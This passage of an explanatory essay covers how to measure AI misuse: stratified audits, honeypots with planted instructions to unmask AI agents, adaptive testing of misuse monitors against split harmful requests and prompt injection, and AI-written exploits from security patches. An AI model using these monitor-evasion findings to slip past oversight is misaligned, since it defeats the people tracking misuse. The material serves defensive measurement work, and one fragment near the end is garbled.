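The company can narrow the range without reading more conversations by using stratified sampling, which divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and samples some groups more heavily than others. Suppose a secret risk score picks out 100,000 suspicious conversations, which contain 4,000 of the 5,000 cases. Reviewers read 20,000 of the suspicious conversations and 80,000 of the other 9.9 million.

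They find about 800 cases in the suspicious group, each standing for 5, and about 8 in the rest, each standing for about 124. The weighted total is 4,000 + 1,000 = 5,000, which is correct. The range shrinks by about half because chance now has much less effect on the estimate for most of the cases.

If the score leaks, adversaries will learn to look ordinary. The table shows what happens to the estimate when they do, with the same 100,000 conversations read each time.

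| | Cases found in the suspicious group | Cases found in the rest | Estimated total | 95% range for prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strata | – | 50 overall | 5,000 | 0.036% to 0.064% |
| Strata, score still secret | 800 | 8 | 5,000 | 0.043% to 0.057% |
| Three-quarters of the suspicious cases now look ordinary | 200 | 32 | 5,000 | 0.036% to 0.064% |
| All of them look ordinary | 0 | 40 | 5,000 | 0.035% to 0.065% |

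After the leak, the company loses its extra precision, but its estimate stays right on average, whereas a detector whose detection rate has fallen would give a wrong answer. When cases among the ordinary-looking conversations jump from 8 to 32, the company can also tell that adversaries have worked out the score. Both benefits depend on reading some of those conversations every time. If the company read only the suspicious group, its estimate would fall from 4,000 to 1,000 although misuse hadn't changed.

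The image-sharing site Pinterest runs a system like this every day. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), the system is more likely to pick posts with more views and higher risk scores, and a language model then labels the selected posts. Posts without a score get a typical one, so new material always has some chance of selection. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

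In a simulation, using the score made the range about 46% narrower. The researchers then made the score worse at telling violations from ordinary posts, roughly as a leak would. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the range widened by 27% in the moderate case and 63% in the severe one. Relying too heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the range 2.9 times as wide because a few low-scoring posts then carried very large weights.

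### Tax audits

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who want to know how they choose whom to audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns with a formula called the Discriminant Function (DIF) to select returns for ordinary audits. A federal statute lets it keep its selection standards secret, and legal advice in the IRS's *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019) applies that protection to the scores too.

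Besides using its secret formula, the IRS runs random audits under its National Research Program. According to its *National Research Program Overview* (2023), the agency uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and update the formula. Returns with no errors are as useful for updating the formula as returns with large ones, since the update requires examples of both. An AI company could similarly use random audits to retrain a detector on misuse it missed.

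The programme is small and slow. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, reports that the sample fell from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to about 4,000 in recent years. The estimate for 2014 to 2016 came out in October 2022. AI models now help form the strata. Every return still has a chance of selection in one sample of 1,500, while a second sample of 2,500 concentrates on returns where an audit is likely to raise the tax bill a lot.

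Examiners also miss things, so the IRS compares the results of different examiners to estimate how much the less successful ones overlooked. This adjustment raises its estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting by about 92%, which means nearly half of the final figure is a statistical inference. As GAO notes, the adjustment can still be too low if some kinds of evasion escape every examiner, and the IRS publishes no margin of error.

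Some kinds of evasion escaped almost every examiner. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) looked at 98 people who confessed to hiding money offshore after going through a random audit that checked for undeclared foreign accounts. Examiners had flagged fewer than five of them. This somewhat overstates the failure, because people caught in an audit had less left to confess.

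A second comparison avoids that problem. Random audits from 2006 to 2013 suggested that the richest 0.01% of taxpayers evaded less than 0.05% of the tax they owed. Ordinary audits, which reached about 17% of the group each year, found unpaid tax worth 1.2% of what the whole group owed. The true rate would therefore be at least 1.2%, even if the taxpayers who weren't audited had evaded nothing.

Guyton and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which people can pay a fixed cost to make tax evasion harder to detect. A shell company, for example, is rarely worth paying for unless someone is hiding millions. If AI misuse follows the same pattern, a random audit will measure misuse by ordinary scammers well but misuse by state hackers badly, because state hackers can afford software that makes each request look harmless.

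### Samples of what people see

Meta estimates how much content breaks its rules by sampling views instead of posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once (Facebook, 2019). Reviewers label the sample, and the resulting prevalence figure includes posts that the company removed too late and posts that nobody reported. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a prevalence of 0.07% to 0.08% of views for nudity and sexual activity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026.

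Counting views reduces the reward for seeking exposure. Operation Overload's posts would barely affect the figure if few people saw them, however many fact-checkers wrote about them. But views are a poor guide to the harm from scams, since a message that only one person reads can cost them their savings.

The weakest part of Meta's system seems to be the labelling. Late in 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, much as the company had explained an earlier rise. The same document announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next reports onwards. The next enforcement report showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps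 in enforcement. The fall may well be real, but a change of reviewer could also produce one. A company can distinguish a real change from a change in labelling by having the old and new reviewers label the same sample whenever it changes its method.

### Decoys

A company can't audit attackers who never use its service, but defenders can observe some of them with a honeypot. This is a decoy, such as a server with an obvious weakness, that exists only to record whoever breaks in. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) was an early attempt to spot AI agents this way. Its decoy servers contained hidden instructions that an AI agent might obey and a person would ignore, and they also measured how fast the visitor replied. In about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents. These counts don't give the share of attackers that were AI agents, because a single attacker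 can make thousands of attempts.

Newer agents are better at rejecting planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses decoys that ask for information as a normal part of the job. For example, a fake server releases passwords only after the agent names its model and writes a short record of the change it is making. If the agent gives no usable name, software compares the writing with samples from known models. The system picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time.

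The decoys also identify the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model, so an agent that later tries to log in with the blanked-out text reveals its harness. With four harnesses, the method identified the right one in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the model. The writing test can only return the closest match among models the researchers already know, so it would mislabel an attacker's model that is new to them.

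Unlike the subjects of a random audit, attackers can leave. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test of an attack agent called Rouxii, which recognised publicly available decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included specific clues and 19% of the time without them. Suppose 1,000 attackers find a decoy, 200 of them are AI agents, and only agents that recognise the decoy leave. Agents would make up about 17% of the attackers who stay if they had no clues, and under 1% if they had them. Publishing a description of a decoy could therefore make AI attacks look much rarer than they are.

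Decoys are more useful for showing which tools attackers use than for estimating how common AI attacks are. Defenders can keep decoys effective for longer by changing them often. Attackers can read the code that Pasquini and colleagues published, but it includes a system for generating new traps.

### Keeping some signals back

If a company bans accounts based on a secret signal, adversaries can work out the signal by seeing which of their test accounts get banned. A signal meant for measurement should therefore never trigger a ban. Pinterest, for example, takes no action against any post or user based on its measurement labels.

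The rule is uncomfortable to follow when the measurement turns up a fraud in progress. A reasonable compromise is to act on the cases that reviewers confirm in the random audit. The owner of such an account learns that someone recognised the misuse, but learns nothing about the secret signals, because the account was chosen at random.

Secret signals also need replacing, since some will leak and others will become less accurate as models change. The company should run each new signal alongside the old one for a few months before switching. Otherwise a sudden shift in the published series could come from either the new signal or a real change in misuse.

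Outsiders can't check a method they can't see, so the company needs an auditor who can see it. Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its enforcement figures, including prevalence. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) contains EY's opinion that the figures for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects". EY assessed whether the figures met the criteria specified for the report, not whether those criteria measure harm well. Such an audit is still a useful check that a company calculated its numbers the way it described.

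### Proving what the secret method was

Even with an auditor, a critic can object that a company could change its secret method after seeing an embarrassing result. The standard cryptographic answer is a commitment. The company writes the whole method in a file, including the signals, the strata and the instructions to reviewers, and adds a long random string. It then runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint with the date.

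Nobody can work out the method from the fingerprint, and the random string stops adversaries from guessing likely methods and testing them. When the company retires the signals, perhaps a year later, it publishes the file. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the one published earlier. Changing even a comma in the file would change the fingerprint, and no known computer could find another file with the same fingerprint.

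A commitment proves only that the method existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since. An auditor still has to check that the company followed the method, and the commitment doesn't show whether the method was good. A dishonest company could also commit to ten methods and reveal only the one with the most flattering result. Numbering the commitments in public and promising to reveal every one prevents this.

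The random sampling needs similar protection, because a company that generates its own random numbers could redraw until it liked the sample. It could instead publish a fingerprint of the month's full list of conversations, then let the next public lottery result determine which ones reviewers read. The company couldn't predict the draw or later drop awkward conversations from the list without changing the fingerprint.

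### Bounds for what no sample reaches

Some adversaries will escape every audit and decoy, and capture-recapture can't count cases that could never appear on any list. In such situations, a single figure often depends on an assumption that nobody believes. The economist Charles Manski has argued that researchers should instead report the whole range of answers consistent with the data and with assumptions they can defend.

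Suppose a company has confirmed 3,000 cases of misuse and can defend a detection rate between 15% and 40%. The total is then between 3,000 ÷ 0.40 = 7,500 and 3,000 ÷ 0.15 = 20,000 cases. Unlike the 95% range from a random audit, this range doesn't narrow as the company confirms more cases, because its width comes from not knowing the detection rate. The middle of the range is also no more likely than the ends, so quoting 13,750 as a best guess would bring back the false precision.

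The higher and lower detection rates need separate evidence. To estimate the higher rate, the company's staff could imitate last year's known methods on 200 test accounts. If the detector catches 80, the rate is 40%, and real adversaries who have since adapted should be harder to catch. To estimate the lower rate, the company could take 200 misusing accounts that police or victims uncovered without its help and check how many it had already flagged. If it had flagged 30, the rate is 15%.

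The range should include the sampling error in both tests. With 200 accounts each, the lower rate could be as low as about 10% and the higher one as high as about 47%, which widens the bounds to roughly 6,400 and 30,000. Most of the extra width is at the top, so the company should spend its testing money on the lower rate first. That rate is also harder to justify, because accounts that police find belong to people who made some mistake, and the detection rate for more careful adversaries may be well below 15%. The company should say which adversaries the range covers, for example those whose victims sometimes complain.

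Guyton and colleagues took a similar approach to tax evasion. In random audits alone, the top 1% of earners accounted for 11.4% of unreported income. Under cautious, moderate and bold assumptions about what the audits missed, that share rises by 9 to 33 percentage points. Every value in that range suggests that random audits understate evasion by the rich.

Whether a range is too wide therefore depends on the decision. If a company would hire more investigators for anything above 5,000 cases, a range of 7,500 to 20,000 is narrow enough. If the threshold is 10,000, the true number could be on either side of it, so the company needs a better estimate of the detection rate before deciding.

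Trends are harder to estimate. If the company confirmed 2,800 cases last year, the same two rates give 7,000 to about 18,700 cases for that year, which overlaps almost entirely with this year's range. The company can't say whether misuse rose unless it makes an assumption about how the detection rate changed. If it can show that detection did not improve, perhaps because last year's detector ran unchanged and the same number of investigators reviewed its flags, then more confirmed cases must mean more misuse. If the count had instead fallen to 2,600 this year, the company couldn't tell from the same assumption whether misuse fell, because adversaries who had learned to hide would produce the same drop.

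## Experiments that allow for adaptation

The higher detection rate in that example applies to adversaries who have learned nothing since last year. Most published detector scores have the same weakness. Researchers collect examples of misuse, run a detector on them and report the share it catches, but the people who produced the examples weren't trying to get past that detector.

A fixed test set can also overstate the performance of a detector that recognises only well-known attacks. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five products that screen requests to chatbots. Some recognised well-known jailbreaks but missed plainly harmful requests. LLM Guard, for example, caught none of the plainly harmful requests in nine of the eleven harm categories and 3.3% in the other two. GPT-4, when simply asked whether each request was harmful, caught at least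 70% in ten of the eleven.

### Testing on later data

One cheap improvement is to train a detector on older examples and test it on newer ones. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued for this with detectors of malicious Android apps. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended *TESSERACT*, repeated the work with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Their three rules suit AI misuse equally well:

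- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The malicious and legitimate examples must come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may only learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malicious examples in the test must match the real share, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

They scored two detectors by F1, which combines precision with the detection rate and is 1 for a perfect detector. The detectors scored 0.85 and 0.84 when the years were mixed at random, but 0.47 and 0.36 when trained on 2014 and tested on the following four years. Random mixing puts relatives of nearly every kind of malware into the training data, including kinds that nobody had seen in 2014. Breaking the rule about malware shares can hide the decline. With 90% malware in both training and test data, the same detectors scored 0.80 and 0.84 on the later years.

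*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a detector keeps working over time, using jailbreaks from 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because most of the jailbreaks changed gradually, and the researchers warn that it fails against completely new ones. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it.

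Detection rates can also drop sharply from one model version to the next. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They set their detectors to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 later versions, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight Meta model. They had caught more than 99% for the Meta version just before it. Nobody in this experiment was trying to evade detection. A commercial detector, Pangram, flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 79.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

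GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of earlier models by the same company. A company could therefore compare a new model's vocabulary with its predecessors' and retest the detector immediately if the gap is large. Keeping every old detector running is a poor substitute for retesting, because the researchers' 23 separate detectors together caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

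Some newer detectors seem to hold up better. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 news articles published after the detectors' release. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95.2% of the AI-written articles and 1.8% of the human ones. But the labels came from a later version of Pangram, so an AI-written article that fooled both detectors would be labelled human and counted as a correct answer. The results therefore show strong agreement between two detectors, but are weaker evidence about the true detection rate.

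### Letting a simulated adversary try

Later data include people's reactions to older detectors, but not to one that nobody has used yet. To estimate how people will react to a new detector, testers have to play the adversary. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which covers attacks that plant instructions in what an AI agent reads, distinguishes an adversary who doesn't know the defence from one who knows it and tries to evade it. Only a test against the informed adversary can support a claim that the defence is robust. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out such a test in writing, including what a good or bad result would mean. Deciding that beforehand makes it harder for testers to explain away a bad result.

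For a misuse detector, the plan should answer these questions:

- What does the adversary know? Testers can start with what the company has published, then add the verdict on each attempt, and then the full rules in case they leak.
- How many tries does the adversary get, and what does each cost in time or money?
- What harm must survive? A scam message that no longer asks for money may pass the filter, but it isn't a scam any more.
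- Which threshold will the detector use? Testers should fix it on separate data, at a false-positive rate the company could accept in practice.

Experiments should report the detection rate as a curve against the adversary's effort. A hypothetical detector might catch 80% of first attempts, 60% after five tries and 30% after fifty. Careless adversaries would face the 80% rate, but those able to keep trying would eventually face only 30%.

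Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and in others an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page. They tested 17 detector set-ups. A detector that judged the overall purpose of the conversation had a ranking score of 0.96 on split requests but only 0.52, about as good as chance, on planted instructions. A detector that judged the agent's latest action scored 0.95 on split requests and 0.99 on planted instructions.

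These detectors were worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues wanted the first flag to come after the agent's first harmful step but before it achieved the harmful goal. On split requests, the detector that judged actions did this in 43% of harmful transcripts when the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results, and in 21% when they set it beforehand. Most of its other flags came too early, often when the agent was only preparing.

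The researchers simulated the adversary by having another AI model edit 40 flagged transcripts of each kind. They told the model where and why the detector had flagged each transcript and gave it up to five tries. Software and an AI judge checked that the harm survived the edits. The adversary succeeded on 5 of the 40 planted-instruction transcripts against the detector that judged the conversation's purpose. Without a check that the planted instructions still asked for the same harm, the researchers would have counted 8. All five successes came on the first try, so the curve drops from 40 caught to 35 and then stays flat. The adversary succeeded on none of the planted-instruction transcripts and one of the split-request ones against the detector that judged actions, at the threshold for a 10% false-positive rate.

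Pramod and colleagues don't treat those reassuring numbers as an estimate of what a live adversary could do. Their adversary could change the words around the agent's recorded actions but not the actions themselves, whereas a live attacker can start again and get the agent to act differently. The adversary was also the same model that had written the transcripts. They cite two studies in which the agent itself is the attacker and so chooses its own actions. In one, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten trials, and in the other at least 65% of attacks got through. A live misuser probably falls somewhere between these results, but Pramod and colleagues say this "is not testable on a frozen corpus". A company that wants to know has to let testers attack a working copy of its service.

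### What the test cases leave out

Choosing the wrong unit of analysis can undermine an experiment as much as choosing the wrong adversary. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared detectors on 336 scenarios, with attacks that involved two kinds of harm and were spread over several sessions. A detector that judged one session at a time had a precision of 96.2% but caught only 44.6% of the attacks, because in the rest no single session looked harmful enough. The paper's own detector, also called Magnet, lists the harmful components each user has obtained and flags the user once the list covers enough of a known attack. It caught 75.0% of the attacks, with a precision of about 95%.

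A company that tested the one-session detector only on attacks that fit in one session might measure a detection rate of 90%. If real attacks resembled those in the study, dividing the company's count of confirmed cases by 0.9 would give only half the true number.

The 96.2% precision needs correcting too, because the researchers balanced their test set. If half the scenarios were attacks, the one-session detector wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the innocent ones. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be about 34%.

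Isak and Dressman also tried one countermeasure at six strengths. The rival detector in the table keeps only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history.

| Strength of the countermeasure | Attacks caught by the rival | Attacks caught by Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Anyone who had stopped at 15 would have preferred the rival. Each figure is based on about 100 attacks, so chance moves it by about 5 points. That could explain most of the ups and downs, but not the drop from 71% to 44%. Magnet's 75% is still a rate for adversaries who haven't reacted to it, since Isak and Dressman assume an attacker who uses only one account and doesn't adapt.

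### Measuring what a publication changed

Testers can estimate how adversaries might react to a publication, but a company that has already published can measure how they reacted. For comparison, it needs indicators that it could have published but didn't, and it can use the secret signals it keeps for measurement.

Suppose investigators learn of fraud cases from victims' complaints and search each case for two groups of indicators. Before the company publishes anything, each group turns up in 60 of every 100 cases. The company publishes one group and withholds the other. Afterwards the published indicators turn up in 20 of every 100 cases and the withheld ones in 50. The published group has fallen by 40, but the withheld group fell by 10 without being published, so publication accounts for a fall of 30:

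effect of publication = (60 − 20) − (60 − 50) = 30

Economists call this a difference in differences. It assumes that both groups would have fallen equally if the company had published nothing. The best check is to follow both groups for several months before the release and see whether they move together. With only 100 cases before and 100 after, the estimated effect is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 12 to 48 if the four figures are treated as independent.

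Several things can spoil the comparison:

- The company seizes servers on the day it publishes their addresses. If the seizure alone would have cut the published sightings by 25, publication accounts for only 5 of the 30. The hackers in the Contagious Interview campaign mostly left exposed sites up until somebody removed them, so a study of that group could easily mistake takedowns for a reaction to publication. The company can avoid this by seizing the servers behind both groups, or by waiting.
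- Adversaries change everything at once. If both groups fall to 20, the formula gives an effect of zero, although publication may have caused the whole fall of 40. Automatic rebuilding like GTG-20006's could wipe out withheld indicators along with the published ones. Even in the original example, some of the withheld group's fall of 10 may be a reaction to the publication, and the true effect would then lie between 30 and 40.
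- The withheld indicators leak, or another security firm publishes them. This also makes the effect look too small. Dropping the leaked ones is tempting, but indicators that leak are probably easier to notice than the rest, so analysts should report the result both with and without them.
- More people look for the published indicators after the release, which raises the number of sightings. The same investigators should search for both groups, in the same way, before and after.
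- The company withholds its best indicators. These are often the hardest for adversaries to change and would have lasted longer anyway. Drawing lots solves this.

The decline of "delve" in academic abstracts was an accidental experiment of this kind. Less famous words served as the withheld group, but nobody assigned the words to groups at random.

### Releasing indicators in batches

A company that doesn't want to withhold anything for long can publish in batches, in random order. Each batch serves as the withheld group until the company publishes it. In the table, the company publishes batch A before month 2, batch B before month 3 and batch C before month 4. At the start of month 3, police also arrest many of the fraudsters.

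| Month | Sightings of A per 100 cases | Sightings of B per 100 cases | Sightings of C per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Batch B falls by 40 in month 3, but batch C falls by 25 in the same month while still secret, so publication explains only 15 of the 40. Without the other batches, the company might credit publication with the whole fall. The effect of publication is half as large as in month 2 because the arrests left fewer sightings for it to reduce. The proportional effect is the same, with published indicators turning up 40% as often as unpublished ones in both months. When the underlying level is changing, the proportion is the better figure to report.

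The company should compare batch B with batch C, not batch A. Batch A had little room to fall further, so it drops by only 10 in month 3, and using it as the comparison would raise the estimated effect from 15 to 30. Month 4 can't be used to estimate the effect because it has no unpublished batch.

If adversaries change everything at once, randomising indicators in batches doesn't help, but the company can randomise whole campaigns instead. It might randomly choose ten of 20 campaigns, publish what it knows about those now and about the other ten in two months, and count how many in each group change their tools before then. If 8 of the first ten and 2 of the others did, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. If the numbers were 6 and 3, it would do so more than one time in three. Few companies track enough campaigns to detect a modest effect, so several might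 have to pool theirs. Adversaries can also react to reports about somebody else's tools, as when Validin's blog post prompted searches for terms it hadn't mentioned.

Researchers have run experiments like this on the organisations whose networks send spam, though apparently not on the spammers. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reports a field experiment on the effect of disclosing how much spam organisations send. In a related experiment on 1,718 networks in eight countries, organisations named on a public ranking site cut their outgoing spam by about 16%. In another, researchers sent security scores and rankings to a randomly chosen half of 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions, and the firms that received them then sent less spam on at least one measure.

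These organisations had reputations to protect and didn't want to send spam, so the 16% figure can't be applied to criminals. The experiments show that researchers can randomise the disclosure of security information on a large scale. In McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, Andrew Whinston, one of He's co-authors, argues that better defences would also make computer crime less profitable. To test that, researchers would have to track the spammers, who could have moved to networks outside the experiment.

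There seems to be no published study in which a security company or platform randomised the release of indicators and measured how adversaries reacted. The obstacle may be that other defenders would have to wait for the withheld indicators.

### Less misuse, or less visible misuse

If sightings fall by 30, a company can conclude that its published indicators have become less useful, but not that there is less misuse. The company should also report the number of cases, because a rate of 20 sightings per 100 cases could come from 20 sightings in 100 cases or 10 in 50. If victims still bring 100 cases a month, the fraudsters have probably changed their tools and carried on. If the cases fall to 50, there may be less fraud, or the fraudsters may have turned to people who are less likely to complain. A random audit, or a count of the bank accounts that receive victims' money, would help to tell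 these two explanations apart. As when measuring a detection rate, the cases must come from a source that doesn't use the indicators.

Displacement can make a publication look far more effective than it was. Suppose two groups of campaigns each have 500 victims a month, and the company publishes what it knows about one group. That group's victims fall to 300, while the other group's rise to 650 because some fraudsters have switched campaigns. The difference-in-differences estimate is 350 fewer victims a month (200 + 150), but the total has fallen by only 50, from 1,000 to 950. The company could detect the problem by also checking the total, as long as the fraudsters moved to a campaign it was watching.

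The fall may also be temporary. Fraudsters who have to replace their tools may stop for a few weeks, and a company that measures only the first month would count the pause as a success. Measuring again after three and six months would show whether victims' complaints had returned, even if the old indicators had not.

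## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

A company can measure how adversaries react to a publication only after publishing, so it has to choose its first release without knowing how they will react. Publishing an indicator lets other platforms search for the same adversaries, lets outsiders check the company's claims, and gives lawmakers better evidence than rumour. But adversaries can read it too and learn how the company detected them.

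People who work on software security have argued for decades about what to publish, to whom and when. They have better data than anybody has on AI misuse, because software flaws get public catalogue numbers and dates.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

When somebody finds a flaw that attackers could use, they can tell only the company that makes the software (the vendor) or make it public. The vendor then releases a patch, and users install it sooner or later.

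Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers with Symantec security products for flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. They found 18, which attackers had been using for 312 days on average, mostly against very few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Part of that rise comes from a change in how Bilge and Dumitras counted. Before disclosure, they counted downloads of files that they later knew to be malicious. After it, they counted detections by antivirus software, and antivirus companies write new detection rules once they know about a flaw. The chance of detecting an attack therefore changed at about the same time as the number of attacks. They also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret. Some of the rise is surely real, since attackers do follow disclosures. Of the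 other flaws from those years that attackers eventually used, they had begun using 42% within 30 days of disclosure. But nobody can tell from these data how much of a 100,000-fold increase came from attackers learning about the flaws through disclosure.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on public flaws with attacks on flaws that were still secret but later became public. They recorded attacks on 14 honeypots in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched the attacks to 328 randomly chosen flaws. For each period, they subtracted the change in attacks on secret flaws from the change in attacks on public flaws without a patch. They report that, on average, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day and patching a known flaw removed 0.48.

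Both averages seem to contain an error. In the fourth period, attacks on the public flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the results table records this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publication adds about 0.25 attacks a day and patching a known flaw has almost no effect. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study, so the 0.25 could easily be due to chance. A regression in the same paper estimates that publication adds 0.11 attacks a day. Publication plausibly increases attacks, but the study is much weaker evidence for a large effect than it appears from its headline figures.

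Its finding about speed is more interesting. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days after if there was one. Arora and colleagues think that patches show attackers where the flaw is. (Flaws that come with a patch may also be the ones attackers want most, which would produce the same gap.)

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full and limited disclosure of security flaws. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets, but the total number of attacks was the same. A study of only the first few weeks would therefore have found an increase. The effect was stronger when many flaws were disclosed at once, perhaps because attackers prefer to strike when defenders are busy. If people who misuse AI behave similarly, it is a bad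 idea to release a long threat report when security teams are already busy.

Disclosure also makes vendors hurry, a benefit that attack counts leave out. Arora and a different set of co-authors found in 2005 that vendors released patches sooner when disclosure came early. Attackers may hurry too. Bilge and Dumitras mention the 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which somebody sent the malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. They take this as a sign that the attackers wanted to use the flaw as much as possible while it still worked.

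### Disclosure with a deadline

The usual compromise is to tell the vendor first and the public later, on a date the vendor can't move. The best-known example is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies. A vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it does so in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch. Otherwise, the team publishes them on day 90. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to release a patch.

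Google's Project Zero used to let vendors choose the disclosure date for the flaws it found. Many fixes then took more than six months, and some never came, according to the team's policy FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time. That record is impressive, but it has no comparison group, and some vendors would probably have become faster anyway.

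The team also considered sharing its reports privately with organisations affected by a flaw, but by default it refuses. In its experience, this leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who gets included. These problems are relevant to the discussion below, where private sharing looks very good in theory.

Since July 2025 Google Project Zero has been testing a brief public notice, issued within about a week of reporting a flaw, that gives the vendor, the product and the dates but no technical details. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial, calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It is meant to warn companies that build the affected software into their own products, so that they are ready for the patch. The trial is still running, and Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws reported to Apple as recently as the end of October 2026.

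Such notices are harmless only if it is hard to find the flaw from a product name. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well AI can find and fix software flaws, cites an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of a rediscovery during a 90-day deadline is about 1.4%. If AI made rediscovery ten times as common, the chance would be about 13%, not counting any help from the notice. The survey finds that by October 2025 AI agents could find and fix real flaws without human help, so the old estimate is probably too low now. This is as much a reason to shorten deadlines as to publish fewer notices.

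### From patch to attack in an hour

Releasing a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the software before and after. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn patches into attacks. They gave the models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and Claude Mythos Preview wrote working attacks for eight of them. The first took just under an hour, and the browser version containing the fix would not reach users for another 18 days. On 21 flaws in Windows, where the source code isn't public, the model produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at about $2,000 each.

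The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the Firefox attacks ran against a stand-alone version of the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser. An attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection. Even so, the result undermines the reasoning for withholding details for 30 days after a patch. An attacker with a capable model can recover the details in an afternoon, while a hospital's IT department doesn't have time to do the same. Project Zero made a similar argument for early publication before models were this capable.

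The public record doesn't show the acceleration yet. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 catalogued flaws from the past decade. The number of disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack "has not shifted noticeably so far". Both findings can be right. Writing the attack may no longer be the slow step, few attackers may have had access to the best models, or the first attacks may come sooner without anybody noticing. The last possibility is the familiar problem with d, and records of detected attacks can't rule it out.

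AI companies also reveal information indirectly whenever they change a filter. An adversary who resends the same list of requests after each update can work out what the company has started to block, even if its threat report omits it.

### Published takedowns

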